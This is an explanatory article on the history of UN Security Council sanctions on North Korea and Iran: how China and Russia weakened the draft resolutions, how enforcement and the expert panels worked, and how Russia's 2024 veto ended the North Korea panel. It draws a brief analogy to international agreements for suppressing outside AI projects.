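# Great-power unity and defection in UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran, and what the record says about jointly suppressing AI projects

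## How Security Council sanctions on North Korea and Iran work

In October 2006 the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear and missile programs, and ten weeks later it did the same to Iran. The Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voted for both resolutions. They kept voting together for tougher sanctions until 2010 on Iran and until the end of 2017 on North Korea. This cooperation later broke down. The United States left its nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. In March 2024 Russia, by then using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that tracked breaches of the North Korea sanctions. The UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, but Russia and China deny that they are in force.

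The five permanent members of the Security Council all said they opposed both nuclear programs, but they did not stay united. They had also bound themselves to do less than their votes suggest. This record is relevant to some proposals for governing artificial intelligence, in which the leading powers would agree on limits and jointly suppress outside AI projects, meaning advanced projects run by a state, firm or group that has not joined the agreement. Such an agreement might break down in the same way, or it might not, since policing AI projects differs from policing centrifuges.

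### How a sanction becomes binding

The Security Council's power to impose sanctions comes from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39, the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists. Article 41 then lets it choose measures short of armed force, such as cutting economic relations, stopping rail, sea and air traffic, or breaking off diplomatic ties. Article 42 covers the use of force. Under Article 25, all UN members "agree to accept and carry out" the Council's decisions, which makes sanctions legally binding even on states that voted against them or have no seat on the Council.

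The Council has fifteen members, five permanent and ten elected by the General Assembly for two-year terms. A sanctions resolution needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting no. The United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains that a permanent member that dislikes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain. The resolution still passes if it gets nine votes.

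States must do what a Security Council resolution "decides" they shall do, but they may decline to do what it only "calls upon" them to do. Two neighbouring paragraphs of resolution 1747 on Iran, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007), show the difference. In the first, the Council decides that Iran shall export no arms and that all states shall refuse to buy them. In the second, it only calls upon states to show "vigilance and restraint" in selling tanks, combat aircraft and warships to Iran, so a government that went on selling Iran tanks in 2008 broke no obligation under that paragraph. The Council turned this request into a ban in 2010 with resolution 1929, but some of that resolution's other measures were still voluntary. Crail, writing for the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, noted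 that it placed mandatory restrictions on people and firms in the nuclear and missile programs but only called for further steps on finance and shipping.

### The resolutions

The table draws on the Arms Control Association for North Korea and on the same group's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*. It omits resolutions that neither imposed nor lifted sanctions. It lists votes in the order for, against, abstaining.

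| Resolution | Date | Event behind it | Vote | Main new measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North Korea** | | | | |
| 1718 | 14 Oct 2006 | First nuclear test | 15–0–0 | Ban on heavy arms, nuclear and missile goods, luxury goods; asset freezes; sanctions committee |
| 1874 | 12 June 2009 | Second nuclear test | 15–0–0 | Arms embargo widened to nearly all weapons; Panel of Experts |
| 2087 | 22 Jan 2013 | Satellite launch | 15–0–0 | Clearer right to seize and destroy cargo; more names listed |
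| 2094 | 7 Mar 2013 | Third nuclear test | 15–0–0 | Block on bulk cash; limits on banking ties |
| 2270 | 2 Mar 2016 | Fourth nuclear test, satellite launch | 15–0–0 | Mandatory inspection of all cargo |
| 2321 | 30 Nov 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | 15–0–0 | Annual cap on coal exports |
| 2371 | 5 Aug 2017 | Two tests of intercontinental missiles | 15–0–0 | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
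| 2375 | 11 Sept 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | 15–0–0 | Textile export ban; refined oil capped at 2 million barrels a year |
| 2397 | 22 Dec 2017 | Intercontinental missile test | 15–0–0 | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels, crude capped at 4 million; workers abroad to go home within two years |
| **Iran** | | | | |
| 1737 | 23 Dec 2006 | Refusal to suspend uranium enrichment | 15–0–0 | Ban on nuclear and missile goods; asset freezes; sanctions committee |
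| 1747 | 24 Mar 2007 | Continued refusal | 15–0–0 | Ban on Iran's arms exports |
| 1803 | 3 Mar 2008 | Continued refusal | 14–0–1 | First binding travel ban |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | Continued refusal | 12–2–1 | Ban on heavy arms sales to Iran; Panel of Experts |
| 2231 | 20 July 2015 | Nuclear deal of 14 July | 15–0–0 | Lifting of sanctions, with a way to restore them |

The permanent members voted yes all fourteen times. Only elected members dissented, and only over Iran. Indonesia abstained in 2008, unconvinced that more sanctions would help, and in 2010 Brazil and Turkey voted no while Lebanon abstained.

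Each round of sanctions on North Korea followed a specific event, either a nuclear test or a rocket launch, while Iran's offence was continuing to enrich uranium. Each sanctions resolution on Iran asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects declared nuclear material, to report within 60 or 90 days on whether enrichment had stopped, and Iran's continued refusal became the case for the next round. Even when the trigger was clear, the Council's speed varied. It responded to North Korea's first nuclear test in five days but took 82 to respond to the fifth, while the powers bargained over the text.

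Open Nuclear Network's *UN Security Council Sanctions on the DPRK* describes sanctions on North Korea that narrowly targeted the elite and the weapons programs up to 2012, broadened to a limited extent until 2015, and then expanded rapidly in 2016 and 2017 until they came close to a comprehensive embargo. The Council's sanctions on Iran never went that far and did not ban the country's ordinary exports.

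Resolution 2231 endorsed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the deal that Iran reached on 14 July 2015 with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The talks had taken some 20 months, according to USIP's *The U.N. Resolutions*. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear activities under IAEA monitoring, and the other side agreed to lift sanctions. Relief began only after the IAEA verified, on 16 January 2016, that Iran had taken the required first steps. The resolution kept restrictions on arms sales for five years and on missile transfers for eight, and set up a procurement channel through which Iran had to buy goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. For ten years it also allowed a participant to restore the old UN sanctions through snapback, a procedure that no veto could stop.

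### Who does the enforcing

Article 48 of the UN Charter leaves member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and the UN has no customs service, coast guard or bank regulator of its own. According to the United Nations page on the North Korea sanctions, states must inspect cargo going to or from North Korea, including cargo carried by rail, by road and in personal luggage. They must also close branches of North Korean banks, end correspondent relationships with those banks, remove North Korean ships from their registers, and limit each North Korean embassy on their soil to one bank account. Even after a unanimous Council vote, enforcement therefore depends on people such as harbour masters and bank compliance staff, whose governments may not care whether the work gets done.

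Much of this work starts only after a state makes its own judgement. Resolution 1737, as printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), covers unlisted goods "if the State determines" that they would contribute to enrichment or to missiles that can carry nuclear weapons. A state must impound a ship in port where it has "reasonable grounds" for suspicion, which a government that does not investigate will seldom find.

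Security Council members interpreted resolution 1718 differently from the day they adopted it. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Condemns Nuclear Test by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2006), Japan had already announced that it would close its ports to all North Korean vessels and refuse all North Korean imports, far more than the resolution required. China said it did not approve of inspecting North Korean cargo. Argentina promised to implement all the provisions but said it did not intend to legislate on dual-use material. All fifteen members still voted for the resolution. China's reservation did not put it in breach, because the 2006 text only called for inspections, in accordance with each state's own laws, and the Council did not make them compulsory until ten years later.

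### Committees and panels

The Council set up a sanctions committee for each country, the 1718 Committee for North Korea and the 1737 Committee for Iran, and all fifteen Council members sit on both. A committee decides which people, firms and ships to add to the sanctions list, rules on requests for exemptions, asks states what they have done to comply, takes up alleged violations and reports to the Council every 90 days. The 1718 Committee works by consensus, so elected members as well as permanent ones can in effect veto any decision, even the listing of a single ship. According to the United States, Russia and China have obstructed the revived 1737 Committee at an earlier stage, by preventing it from getting a chair.

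A Panel of Experts investigates violations of each set of sanctions. The UN Secretary-General appoints its members, who specialize in fields such as arms flows and finance. The North Korea panel had seven members at first and eight from 2013, while the Iran panel had eight. Each panel reports violations to the committee and recommends responses, but it is up to the committee and member states to act, and the report may name some of those states as offenders. Ungar's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*, a 2024 paper for the International Crisis Group, describes how a Council member can quietly hamper a panel by putting a "hold" on an expert's appointment, which leaves the post empty.

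The North Korea panel was also vulnerable because its mandate had to be renewed every year. A single Russian veto blocked its renewal, and the mandate lapsed on 30 April 2024. The sanctions themselves have no end date, so ending them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. In March 2024 Russia proposed that the sanctions should also come up for renewal, but Ungar records that the United States and its allies refused. The sanctions remain in force, but no UN panel now monitors them.

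### Four ways to weaken a sanction

A permanent member that wants a sanction to bite less has several ways to get there without voting no.

- Dilution: it weakens the draft before the vote, by narrower bans, exemptions or non-binding wording. Resolution 1718 ruled out military action against North Korea, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn called a concession to Russia and China.
- Lax enforcement: it accepts the measure and does little to apply it. After resolution 1803, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Iran kept seeking equipment and special metals for its missiles, mainly through Chinese front companies.
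- Open breach: it does what the measure forbids. Russia's use of North Korean weapons in Ukraine is the plainest case, since Russia voted for the embargo on buying them.
- Refusal to recognize: it says that the measure has no legal existence. Russia and China took this line on the restored Iran sanctions in March 2026, as the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions* records.

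Diluting a draft resolution is ordinary bargaining, and a state that then complies with the adopted text has breached no obligation. A state defects when it fails to carry out a measure that it voted for or that binds it, whether through lax enforcement, open breach or refusal to recognize the measure.

Lax enforcement is the hardest of these to prove. Front companies hide the real buyer, so an outsider who sees missile parts arrive in Iran cannot easily tell whether a Chinese official deliberately ignored the shipment or was fooled. The problem is not limited to China and Russia. Ungar notes that Britain helped draft the arms embargo on Sierra Leone and was accused of breaking it in 1998, after it emerged that a British firm had supplied weapons despite the embargo.

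The American exit from the JCPOA is hard to classify because the United States abandoned a deal whose sanctions relief it had endorsed in resolution 2231, but did not let forbidden goods through. In March 2026, Russia's delegate argued that the United States and the three European parties had violated both the deal and the resolution so often that they had lost the right to restore the sanctions. France's delegate answered that his country had never violated its obligations under the deal.

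### What sanctions are for

Whether any of this defection mattered depends on what the sanctions were meant to do, and the Council had two aims. The preamble of resolution 1737 describes measures "to persuade Iran to comply" and "also to constrain Iran's development of sensitive technologies". The first aim is coercion, which means changing a government's decision, and the second is constraint, which means denying it the means to act, whatever it decides. The ban on luxury goods for North Korea can only coerce, since those goods have no use in a weapons program. A ban on enrichment equipment mostly constrains. The later bans on coal, textiles and labour abroad could do both because, as the Council acknowledged in resolution 2397, the money from exports and workers helps to pay for the weapons. If a target never gives in, coercion has failed, but that is little evidence about constraint, which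 has to be judged by comparing how fast the program went with how fast it would have gone without the sanctions.

States can also put pressure on a country without a Council vote. Secondary sanctions are penalties that one state, usually the United States, puts on foreign firms or banks for dealing with a sanctioned country. A Chinese or European bank that has broken no law at home may still have to choose between its Iranian customers and its access to dollars. Secondary sanctions can reach companies whose own governments don't enforce sanctions, but they are also a lasting source of disputes among the powers whose votes UN sanctions need. Russia complained in October 2006, on the day the Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea, that unilateral sanctions do not help while the Council is working on a joint approach. Ungar writes that Chinese and Russian officials still treat UN sanctions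 as the only legitimate form of economic coercion.

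## How China and Russia weakened the draft resolutions

Neither China nor Russia vetoed a resolution on the North Korea sanctions until 2022. They got much of what they wanted while the resolutions were still drafts. The United States wrote the drafts on North Korea, a role known as "penholder", and European governments and the United States wrote those on Iran. The sponsor bargained with the other permanent members, removed or softened what they would not accept, and then put the draft to a vote, which was usually unanimous.

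The elected members often saw little of these negotiations. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK* (2017), a briefing by an organisation that follows the Council's work, the United States spent about a week discussing the text of resolution 2397 of December 2017 with China. It showed a draft to the rest of the Council on the morning of 21 December, and experts met to go through it. By late afternoon the draft was "in blue", the form in which members vote on it, and they voted the next day. Resolution 2375 had taken five days that September. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the United States and China settled its final wording late on a Sunday and the Council adopted it the next evening.

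Comparing a draft with the adopted text can understate or overstate what China and Russia removed. The draft that most members first saw in December 2017 already contained China's terms, so the comparison misses the concessions made during the week before. The American draft of September 2017 probably makes the concessions look larger than they were. 38 North's *UNSCR 2375* (2017), an analysis on a website about North Korean affairs, noted that Washington had publicly put forward a text that Beijing would have to veto. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (2017) about the weaker result, "It's a negotiation." Some of the original demands may have been included so that they could be traded away.

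### Keeping force out

Resolution 1718 of October 2006 cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter and says the Council is "taking measures under its Article 41", which covers only steps short of armed force. A reference to Chapter VII alone might have let a government claim later that the Council had authorized an attack. China and Russia had a recent reason to want the limit in writing, since the United States and Britain had cited older Council resolutions to justify invading Iraq in 2003.

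Eleven years later, the United States left the Article 41 phrase out of its draft of 6 September 2017, which the advocacy group Human Rights Voices published as *Draft DPRK Resolution* (2017). The adopted resolution, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017), includes the phrase. So do Resolution 2397 and the draft that the United States put to a vote in 2022.

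The same American draft would have allowed warships to use "all necessary measures", the Council's usual phrase for force, to inspect certain ships on the high seas. These were ships already under an asset freeze and any others that the 1718 Committee listed. In the adopted text, the Council only "calls upon" states to inspect suspect ships, and only with the consent of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. A flag state that refuses must send the ship to a port for inspection. If it does neither, the Committee "shall consider" listing the ship, which all fifteen members must agree to.

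This was a large concession. 38 North pointed out that the United States already believed it could board a ship with the flag state's consent, so the new paragraph gave it no new authority. The original wording would have let navies stop long-distance cargo ships carrying North Korean arms to customers in Africa and the Middle East. But 38 North also had reservations about that wording, because it would have invited armed boardings at a very tense moment.

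### Exempting their own projects

China and Russia also protected particular ventures of their own. The ban on nuclear goods in resolution 1737 exempts equipment for light-water reactors, a common type of power reactor, and low-enriched uranium already assembled into fuel for them. Russia was building such a reactor for Iran at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, and the exemption let it finish and fuel the plant, though the resolution didn't name it. Western governments could accept this because fuel from Russia arguably weakened Iran's case for enriching its own uranium.

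Russia obtained a similar exemption for coal in 2016. Resolution 2270 restricted North Korea's coal exports but exempted foreign coal passing through the North Korean port of Rajin, which a joint Russian-North Korean railway project links to the Russian border town of Khasan. North Korea earns money from handling this Russian coal, and North Korean coal could leave the same port under a Russian label. The United States tried to end the exemption in September 2017 with a paragraph headed "Prevent Illicit DPRK Export of Coal through Rajin".

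It failed, and the adopted text also gave China an exemption. Resolution 2375 orders states to close joint ventures with North Korea but exempts existing Chinese-North Korean hydroelectric projects and the Rajin line. Three months later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* (2017) repeated the Rajin exemption. It also banned the sale of vehicles and machinery to North Korea but allowed spare parts for listed models of North Korean civilian airliners, all of Soviet, Russian or Ukrainian design. After the vote, a Russian diplomat drew attention to the Rajin and spare-parts exemptions, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

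### From the livelihood exception to the cap

Other exceptions had a humanitarian purpose but were much wider. When the Council restricted coal exports in March 2016, it allowed sales that were "exclusively for livelihood purposes", meaning that they supported ordinary North Koreans and did not pay for weapons. The resolution had no test for distinguishing the two kinds of sale and no limit on volume. China bought nearly all of the coal, so in practice it decided whether its own purchases were allowed.

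Resolution 2321 replaced this arrangement in November 2016 with an annual cap on coal exports. A cap is weaker than a ban, but anyone with trade figures can check whether it has been exceeded, whereas nobody could check the purpose of a shipment. In August 2017, resolution 2371 banned the trade altogether. The law firm Steptoe called the ban "the next logical step", as coal was North Korea's largest source of outside revenue.

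The later texts kept the word "livelihood" but changed its effect. Under resolution 2375, it adds a condition to sales of refined oil, which must be exclusively for livelihood purposes as well as within the cap. A supplier needs the Committee's approval in advance to exceed its crude oil limit on livelihood grounds.

### Oil, names and workers in 2017

North Korea's sixth nuclear test, on 3 September 2017, led the United States to ask for far more than it had before. The table shows what happened to the main US demands in the next two resolutions.

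| Measure | US draft, 6 Sept 2017 | Resolution 2375, 11 Sept 2017 | Resolution 2397, 22 Dec 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil | Ban | Each supplier may sell what it sold in the previous 12 months | Cap of 4 million barrels a year for all suppliers together |
| Refined oil | Ban | Cap of 500,000 barrels for the last quarter of 2017, then 2 million a year | Cap of 500,000 barrels a year from January 2018 |
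| Workers abroad | No new permits; expulsion of those who send money to the government | No new permits; existing contracts continue | All to go home within 24 months |
| People added to the list | 5, including Kim Jong Un | 1 | 16 |
| Organizations added to the list | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Joint ventures | Closure within 90 days | Closure within 120 days, with exemptions | No further change |

The Council replaced the main demand, an oil embargo, with two limits. Only condensates and natural gas liquids, both minor fuels, remained fully banned. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, said the resolution would cut North Korea's supply of petrol, diesel and heavy fuel oil by almost half, while Japan's ambassador put the cut in oil imports at about 30 percent. The two figures are roughly compatible if Japan's included crude, which could keep flowing at its old rate. Both estimates relied on a very uncertain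 baseline. 38 North noted that nobody knew how much oil North Korea was importing, and that American and International Energy Agency figures differed by more than 20 percent.

The limit on crude was especially weak. Each supplier could sell no more than it had in the previous twelve months, but the text did not require suppliers to report crude sales, so 38 North described the limit as on the "honor system". Sellers of refined oil, by contrast, had to tell the Committee every thirty days how much they had sold and to whom.

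In December the Council tightened both limits after North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. It set a single ceiling on crude of 4 million barrels, or 525,000 tons, and required reports every 90 days. Security Council Report judged that this essentially let the crude supply continue at its current level, so the gain was the reporting requirement. But it said the new cap of 500,000 barrels on refined oil amounted to a ban on nearly 90 percent of supplies. That cap replaced the annual cap of 2 million barrels before the earlier one had come into effect. The United States had wanted lower figures for both kinds of oil but accepted these to get China's agreement.

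The Council also shortened the list of people and organizations to be sanctioned. The September draft would have frozen the foreign assets of Kim Jong Un, his party and his government. It also listed his sister Kim Yo Jong, three other officials, the airline Air Koryo, the army and several top state bodies. A side-by-side comparison by Human Rights Voices shows that the Council kept one official, Pak Yong Sik, and three organizations. The Council also removed lists of nine ships and 42 kinds of equipment, from vacuum valves to mass spectrometers, and told the 1718 Committee to draw up its own lists within fifteen days. If the Committee did not act, the question would return to the Council.

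In December the United States again proposed sanctioning senior officials, and China again objected. The draft in blue listed 19 people, and the adopted annex lists 16. Fourteen of the 16 represent North Korean banks abroad, and the other two are officials of the party department that runs the munitions industry. The bank representatives may have been more useful targets anyway, since they moved the money. Freezing Kim's assets would mainly have insulted him, unless states could find assets in his name.

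The last change to resolution 2397, made minutes before the vote, extended the deadline for sending North Korean workers home. The draft in blue gave states 12 months to send back all North Koreans earning income abroad, already longer than the United States had first proposed. Lee (2017), a reporter who had obtained that draft, wrote that the vote started late because Haley and her Russian and Chinese counterparts had stepped out of the room. The Council then adopted a text that gave states 24 months. Russia's deputy ambassador complained to the Council about artificial time pressure and said that two years was the minimum Russia could accept, because of the logistics.

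Russia and China had the most to gain from the delay. A summary in London Korean Links' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017) put the number of North Korean workers abroad at nearly 100,000, with about 50,000 in China and 30,000 in Russia, and said the North Korean government was believed to earn more than $500 million a year by taxing them. The extra year was therefore valuable to North Korea too, although the resolution required any state that had sent home fewer than half of its North Korean workers after twelve months to explain why.

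### Energy, banks and the S-300 in the Iran sanctions

The Council did not go nearly this far with Iran. Before resolution 1929 of June 2010, Western governments had discussed measures against Iran's energy industry and its central bank. The adopted text deals with both in its non-binding preamble. The preamble notes a potential connection between Iran's energy revenues and the funding of its nuclear work, and recalls the need for vigilance over dealings with Iranian banks, including the central bank.

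The operative paragraphs on banking are hardly firmer. They "call upon" states to block financial services and refuse new branches of Iranian banks if they have reasonable grounds to believe the business could contribute to the nuclear or missile programs. The UN sanctions never covered Iran's oil and gas exports, the country's main source of income.

The arms ban in Resolution 1929 did not cover the S-300, a long-range air-defence system that Russia had a contract to sell Iran, because of how the resolution defined missiles. The S-300 could have helped protect nuclear sites from air strikes. The resolution bans the sale of heavy weapons to Iran, including missiles and missile systems "as defined for the purpose of the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms". The Register is a voluntary scheme in which governments report their arms transfers, and its missile category leaves out ground-to-air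 missiles unless one person can carry and fire them. For weapons outside the listed categories, the Council asked only for "vigilance and restraint".

President Dmitry Medvedev did bar the S-300 sale by decree in September 2010, three months after the vote, and the decree stood until 2015. But the resolution's wording did not require him to bar the sale, so Russia could reverse the decision without breaking the UN arms ban.

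### Whether the weaker texts were worth having

Critics of China and Russia see this bargaining as sabotage. In *China, Russia Again Block U.N. Action on North Korea*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Klingner (2022) accused the two governments of acting as North Korea's lawyer in the Council by "watering down" texts and keeping names off the sanctions list. 38 North's analysis found that resolution 2375 added little to the pressure on North Korea and was unlikely to be decisive.

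Dilution explains only part of that weakness, because a measure can survive negotiation and still achieve less than its sponsors claim. The ban on North Korean textile exports came through the September bargaining with little change beyond a 90-day grace period for existing contracts, and Japan's ambassador said it would cost North Korea $800 million. 38 North judged much of this sum illusory. Chinese manufacturers sent cloth, buttons and zips to North Korea, workers there sewed the garments, and the finished clothes went back to China, so North Korea kept little more than the wages.

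The better argument that China and Russia weakened the drafts is that some of the wording was vague. Resolution 2397 states the crude oil cap in both barrels and tons but the refined oil cap only in barrels. Arnold (2022), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the 1718 Committee failed for years to agree on a conversion rate, and that this often kept the Panel of Experts from saying definitively that North Korea had exceeded the cap. The Council finished the text in a day or two, and omitting one figure was enough to make the cap hard to enforce without anyone having to argue for a loophole in public.

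Defenders of the compromises reply that the full American draft could not have passed. According to a *Foreign Policy* report carried in the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration Pulls Back from Aggressive U.N. Resolution on North Korea*, Haley faced the prospect of a double veto in September 2017 when she dropped the oil embargo, the boarding powers and the freeze on Kim's assets. The realistic alternative to the weaker text was no resolution, after which the United States might have imposed large-scale secondary sanctions on Chinese and Russian firms. 38 North suspected that this had been the original plan. Such sanctions might have hurt North Korea more, but they could also have started a trade war with China, which accounted for over 90 percent of North Korea's trade before the pandemic (Yeo 2022, *Why further sanctions against North Korea could be tough to add*).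 Without a resolution, China would also have had no UN obligation to restrict its oil sales.

A weak resolution can also serve as a base for stronger measures. 38 North called the September oil cap a "marker for possible future bans", and the Council cut the refined oil allowance by three quarters by the end of the year. The European Union built on the resolutions by banning all refined oil exports to North Korea (UN Security Council, 2019) and tying its humanitarian exceptions to the conditions in resolution 2375. Resolution 1929 gave the United States and the European Union a similar basis for far harsher measures against Iran's banks and oil.

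The events of 2017 support this reply for trade and labour. By Christmas the Council had recovered much of what the United States gave up in September, and on workers it had gone further than the original American draft. It also listed the Ministry of the People's Armed Forces, one of the names it had removed from the draft in September. But it never restored the boarding powers, the freeze on Kim's assets or the closure of the Rajin route. China and Russia made concessions on North Korea's income after each new test, but not on the use of force, the survival of its leadership or their own projects.

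The main drawback of proceeding this way was delay. Seventeen months passed between the first restriction on coal exports and the full ban, and in that time North Korea carried out a nuclear test and launched two intercontinental missiles. A full ban in March 2016 might not have prevented any of this, but each increase in pressure came in response to an advance North Korea had already made.

### From weaker drafts to a veto

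After Resolution 2397, the last to tighten the sanctions, China and Russia began proposing to loosen them. In December 2019, days before the deadline for countries to send North Korean workers home, they circulated a draft that would have ended that requirement, lifted the bans on North Korea's exports of textiles, seafood and statues, and exempted rail and road projects between the two Koreas. They proposed another draft easing sanctions in October 2021. Neither came to a vote, and the United States could have vetoed both. Since each side could now block the other's changes, the sanctions stayed as the Council had left them in 2017.

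The United States tested this deadlock in 2022. In Resolution 2397, the Council had made the unusual promise that it "will take action to restrict further" North Korea's petroleum supply if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one on 24 March, and the next day the United States announced a new draft resolution.

The 2022 talks began in the usual way. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday's Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022), the United States first negotiated with China alone and then sent a draft to all members on 12 April. China and Russia said they did not support it. They offered to back a presidential statement, a formal text that imposes nothing, and promoted their own 2021 draft on sanctions relief. Unlike in earlier talks, they did not otherwise engage with the American text, and they skipped the final round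 of negotiations, although the draft was revised four times.

The proposed oil cuts shrank, as they had in earlier years, but for a different reason. The Jakarta Post (2022) reported that the first draft would have halved the caps, to 2 million barrels of crude and 250,000 of refined products. Some other Council members objected that North Korea already received less oil than it needed and that a deeper cut would punish its population. The United States reduced the cut to 25 percent to satisfy them. The final draft, the UN Security Council's *United States of America* (2022), sets the caps at 3 million and 375,000 barrels. It also gives the refined-product cap in tons, at eight barrels to the ton, which would have settled the conversion dispute for those products.

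The draft would also have banned tobacco sales to North Korea, extended the ban on missile launches to nuclear-capable cruise missiles, and added the Lazarus Group, hackers who reportedly work for North Korean intelligence, to the sanctions list. It would have made humanitarian exemptions easier to obtain, with special provision for the pandemic. On 26 May thirteen members voted for it, and China and Russia voted against. The United Nations (2022) noted that this was the first veto cast on this agenda item.

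The United States based its case on the promise of 2017. In the record of the UN Security Council's *9048th meeting* (2022), the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, counted 23 ballistic missile launches since January, six of them intercontinental. Security Council Report counted only two intercontinental tests, but one would have been enough to trigger the promise. Thomas-Greenfield argued that the Council's silence had given North Korea a "green light". She said the United States had tried to issue milder statements after earlier launches, but other members had told it that even those might cause escalation.

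China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, answered that North Korea had taken steps toward disarmament in 2018 and that the United States had given nothing in return. He said that cutting oil supplies would "sever a lifeline" for ordinary people during a coronavirus outbreak without bringing a nuclear settlement any closer. On the promise, he argued that members should decide through consultation what action to take, and that no single member should dictate it. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called new sanctions a "dead end". He said that sixteen years of sanctions had neither made the region safer nor stopped the weapons programs, and that the measures of 2016 and 2017 had mainly hurt ordinary North Koreans.

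Zhang's answer is hard to reconcile with the wording of the promise. The paragraph, which China and Russia had both voted for, specified that the Council would further restrict petroleum. It did not set the size or timing of the cut, and the United States had already shown that it would bargain over the figure. China and Russia could fairly have held out for a smaller cut, but they did not offer to accept one. Zhang also claimed that most members favoured a presidential statement, but Security Council Report found broad support for the American resolution and no sign that China or Russia had circulated a draft of the statement they said they wanted.

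China and Russia's humanitarian objection was more credible, because other Security Council members shared it and used it to get the proposed oil cut reduced. Those members then voted for the resolution.

The veto sent the dispute to the General Assembly, which had decided in April 2022 to hold a debate whenever a permanent member cast a veto. At the first such debate, on 8 June, China and Russia again blamed the United States. *China, Russia Called to Explain DPRK Veto at UN* (Besheer, 2022), a report for the American broadcaster Voice of America, quotes Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group as saying that until then the three powers "had always agreed to limit their divisions over Korean affairs".

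## How North Korea's violations were monitored and the UN panel ended

China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea in May 2022, but in March 2023 both voted to keep the Panel of Experts, which investigated and reported breaches of the existing sanctions. A year later Russia ended the panel. Eleven governments have since set up a replacement outside the UN. It can publish what it likes but has no official standing with the Security Council.

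### How the panel worked

The panel started in 2009. *Russia Just Gutted the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea*, written for the London defence think tank RUSI by a former finance expert on the panel, says each expert served between one and five years. The panel wrote a midterm and a final report in each year-long mandate. In *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, Green, Gowan and Ungar (2024) count twenty reports over fifteen years, the last 615 pages long.

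The experts could not search a warehouse or compel a witness to testify. They relied on photographs, testimony and information that governments sent them. They sent questions to governments and companies, but resolution 1874 only urged states to cooperate, so a government could leave them unanswered. They visited places where the authorities would receive them. They went to Kyiv on their last trip, in April 2024, because North Korean weapons had turned up in the war in Ukraine.

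Many governments used the panel's reports to tighten their customs and export controls. Hugh Griffiths, a former head of the panel, told the Taipei Times that global banks and insurers relied on independent reports when they froze or closed accounts linked to North Korean networks. George Lopez served on the panel in 2010–2011 and again in 2022–2023. In USIP's *With Russia’s U.N. Veto, Where Do North Korea Sanctions Go From Here?*, he recalls that it regularly proposed names for the sanctions list and found North Korea exceeding UN trade caps threefold. The panel also examined how sanctions harmed ordinary North Koreans, and Lopez credits it with new humanitarian exemptions.

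### Pressure on the experts

Each permanent member always had an expert on the panel, as did Japan and South Korea. The experts were supposed to be independent, but Green and colleagues report long-standing suspicions that some of them answered to their governments. The Chinese and Russian experts routinely challenged their colleagues' evidence, and in 2021 the Chinese expert added dissenting footnotes to a report, which was highly unusual.

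A permanent member could also put a hold on an expert's appointment. The panel's finished reports went to the 1718 Committee, where any member could delay their publication.

The panel's supporters admitted that this affected the results. A former senior member told the Taipei Times that "China is barely mentioned" in the final report, although the report covered finance and overseas workers in useful detail. The reports are therefore better evidence for what they include than for what they leave out. Any finding against Russia or China had survived objections from a Russian and a Chinese expert, but a report may say little about China only because those objections succeeded.

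Lopez describes one case in which a report led to retaliation. In spring 2023 the panel published a short passage and a photograph of rail traffic between Russia and North Korea, which it attributed to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. This angered Russia, and as the next panel was about to start, China insisted that the panel could not survive unless the UN replaced its British coordinator. Lopez calls this demand "vengeful" and says the last panel worked under unprecedented pressure. He held the American seat, so this is one side's account. That year someone also leaked a panel report before it reached the Council, and Chinese officials argued that the leak cast doubt on the experts' respect for confidentiality.

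The panel reported on Russia's arms purchases despite the pressure. Its final report, published in March 2024, gave far more detail about them than Moscow liked, according to Lopez.

### The veto of March 2024

The panel's mandate was due to expire on 30 April 2024, and the United States drafted a resolution to extend it by a year. China wanted the 1718 Committee to report to the Council every 120 days instead of every 90, which would have meant fewer Council meetings on North Korea. Russia asked for a sunset clause, under which the sanctions themselves would lapse unless the Council renewed them each year. Security Council Report found that most members opposed these proposals and that the final draft left most of them out. Under the Council's "silence procedure", a draft counts as agreed unless a member objects by a deadline, and China and Russia objected to versions of the text on 18 and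 21 March.

Russia's demand that the sanctions be renewed yearly would have reversed the effect of the veto. The United States would have needed Russian consent to keep the sanctions, whereas under the existing rules Russia needed American consent to lift them. *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* (Davenport, 2024) reports that Washington called the conditions "completely unacceptable".

The United States, Japan and South Korea tried to win China's support for renewing the panel by agreeing that it would publish fewer reports, since China disliked public accounts of Chinese firms breaking the sanctions. The draft put to the vote asked for a confidential midterm report, according to JURIST's *Russia vetoes renewal of UN expert panel monitoring North Korea* (2024). The three governments hoped that China would then restrain Russia, or at least vote yes and leave Russia isolated. Chinese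 diplomats replied that they had no leverage to stop a Russian veto.

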